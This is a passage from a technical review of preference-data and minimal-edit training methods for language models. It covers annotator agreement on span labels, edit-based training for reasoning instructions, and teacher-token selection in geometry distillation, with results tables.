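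The full protocol yields an average of 10.4 pairs for every two responses, one from the A/B choice and the rest from edits, so the time per pair falls by a factor of more than nine. CH-Wang and colleagues rightly caution against overinterpreting this reduction, because a model learns less from several edits to one response than from the same number of edits to different responses. Training on the sample of 277 stepwise edits worked nearly as well as training on all 1,303. Marking one or two spans per response might therefore be enough, and annotators might not need to see a second response.

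*onPanda* (2026) tested a tool in which annotators correct individual tokens. The tool produced 7.4 preference pairs per prompt, compared with 6 from ranking four responses and 0.95 from ordinary editing. Evaluators preferred its results to those of ordinary editing in 54.8% of comparisons. The test had only three annotators and 21 prompts, so it shows that the method is practical but not that the data are better.

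In the December 2025 study, the four annotators' A/B choices had a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both options were equally common, two annotators would agree about 74% of the time. Their agreement on exact spans and reasons, however, was negligible. Nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so leaving a passage unmarked didn't mean they approved of it. The researchers treat the variety as information about what people want.

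Wu and colleagues also found little agreement on exact boundaries. But two workers agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. The workers were asked to mark all errors of defined kinds and had a reference answer. This suggests span labels can be consistent when the task defines the faults and the analysis ignores exact boundaries. Open-ended likes and dislikes are better suited to guiding a rewrite than to training a model to predict which spans are bad.

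### Editing at the first violation

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids contradictory middle versions by letting the model continue after each correction. The method is meant to make models follow instructions about how to reason, such as to think in Chinese, write only in capitals or stay within a word limit.

The model writes a response. An editor, which is a script for simple rules and GPT-5 for the rest, finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible. The model then discards everything after the edit and continues from the correction. This repeats until the response complies or ten edits have been made. If a model starts thinking in English when it should use Chinese, correcting a few tokens may be enough to switch its language.

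Training raises the probability of only the corrected tokens, and each edit averages less than two tokens. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the text between edits. Unlike Step-DPO, the method does not use rejected text in its loss. An offline version prepares all the edits beforehand, while an online version keeps editing the model's current outputs.

The main experiments used Qwen3-32B. The first three result columns show how often the reasoning followed its instruction, and the last shows accuracy on olympiad problems with no such instruction. All figures are percentages.

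| Training | Familiar instructions | New prompts | New instructions | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating the complete edited responses | 40 | 57 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating complete GPT-5 responses | 92 | 97 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO with a reward for compliance | 64 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits only, offline | 87 | 97 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits only, online | 97 | 95 | 34 | 59 |

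The most informative comparison is between the second and fifth rows. Both methods train on the same edited responses but differ in which tokens the loss covers. Restricting the loss to the edits raised compliance from 40% to 87%. This is some of the best evidence that where a training signal is applied matters when the information stays the same.

Part of the effect comes from how heavily the loss weights corrected tokens. If a response of 2,000 tokens contains 10 corrected ones, those 10 make up 0.5% of the loss in full imitation and all of the correction loss in edit-based training. The other tokens came from the model itself, so imitating them teaches it very little. Giving corrected tokens extra weight in full imitation might close much of the gap.

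Without the penalty, the offline method still reached 85% on familiar instructions but fell from 68% to 30% on new ones. Generalisation therefore depends heavily on keeping the model near its starting point, as well as on the edits.

The comparison with GRPO is less even, because GRPO receives one bit per response while the editor supplies replacement text, sometimes from GPT-5. The untrained model also never followed the instruction to reason in JSON, a structured data format, so GRPO had no successful responses to learn from and stayed at 0%, whereas an editor can still correct responses when every attempt fails.

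A model can learn to follow a format without reasoning well. In a further experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues taught the model to draft an answer, check it against the user's constraints and revise it. When each prompt had one constraint, accuracy rose from 85% to 96% on the kinds of constraint used in training but fell from 93% to 91% on other kinds. Of 631 drafts that broke a constraint, the model detected and revised 18%, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine. The researchers describe a DPO version of their method but did not test it.

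### Minimal edits that nobody writes

Ye, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Edit, Don't Imitate*, use the idea of a minimal edit without producing one. They train models to solve geometry problems from diagrams. Small models often misread the diagram and then reason correctly from the wrong facts. The method builds on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities.

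The student writes a solution, and a program checks the answer. Correct solutions go to GRPO. For an incorrect one, the teacher receives a written description of the diagram, a verified solution and the student's attempt, with instructions to fix all errors with the smallest possible changes. The teacher never writes the corrected version. The method only calculates the probability it gives to each token that the student wrote, and compares this with the student's own probability:

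k_t = log π_student(y_t) − log π_teacher(y_t)

A positive k_t means that the teacher assigns the token a lower probability than the student did, which suggests that the token conflicts with a minimal correction. Training uses only these tokens, about 2% of those in incorrect solutions. In one example, the student mistook the longest side of a right triangle for one of the shorter sides. An ordinary teacher with access to the description assigned lower probabilities to 224 of the 515 tokens, many of them in correct passages. The minimal-edit teacher singled out the phrase that contained the misreading.

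The table shows the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter student model on Geometry3K (a set of geometry problems), MathVerse (a broader test of visual mathematics), and Geoperception (a test of diagram reading).

| Method | Extra information in training | Geometry3K | MathVerse | Geoperception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 32.1% | 37.8% | 17.9% |
| GRPO | answer key | 44.7% | 42.1% | 27.9% |
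| Ordinary distillation, 8B teacher | larger model | 40.4% | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Ordinary distillation with descriptions, 8B teacher | larger model, descriptions | 48.7% | 40.0% | 32.0% |
| Minimal edit, no verified solutions, 8B teacher | larger model, descriptions, answer key | 47.1% | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| Minimal edit, 8B teacher | the same plus verified solutions | 55.4% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| Minimal edit, 2B teacher | descriptions, answer key, verified solutions | 49.8% | 46.9% | 43.8% |

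The full method did best on Geometry3K, but it also had the most information. Without verified solutions, it scored slightly below distillation with descriptions on that test, though well above it on the other two. A frozen copy of the student was almost as good a teacher as the larger model on two of the three tests. This fits the explanation that correcting an attempt is easier than solving the problem, particularly when the solution is available.

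The advantage shrinks for larger student models. With an 8-billion-parameter student, the method reached 69.9% on Geometry3K, compared with 70.8% for distillation with descriptions and 66.4% for GRPO. With a different 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 54.3%, compared with 52.2% for the best of five published competitors.

To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, Ye and colleagues replaced the selected 2% with a random 2%, and training collapsed. This is only weak evidence that the selection is accurate. The teacher's input includes the student's response and an instruction to preserve what is correct, so it gives most of the tokens a high probability simply because it is copying them. Random tokens mostly reflect this copying, so a model could fail to learn from them even if the selected ones were not very accurate.

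The results for the 2-billion-parameter student are also sensitive to the weight given to the corrections. Geometry3K accuracy was 55.4% at the chosen weight of 0.01. At the four other weights tested, from 0.001 to 0.1, it was between 36.6% and 44.2%, below plain GRPO. On Geoperception, all five weights beat GRPO, so the improvement in reading diagrams is more robust. The method also misses some errors. In the triangle example, it did not mark every repetition of the student's misreading.
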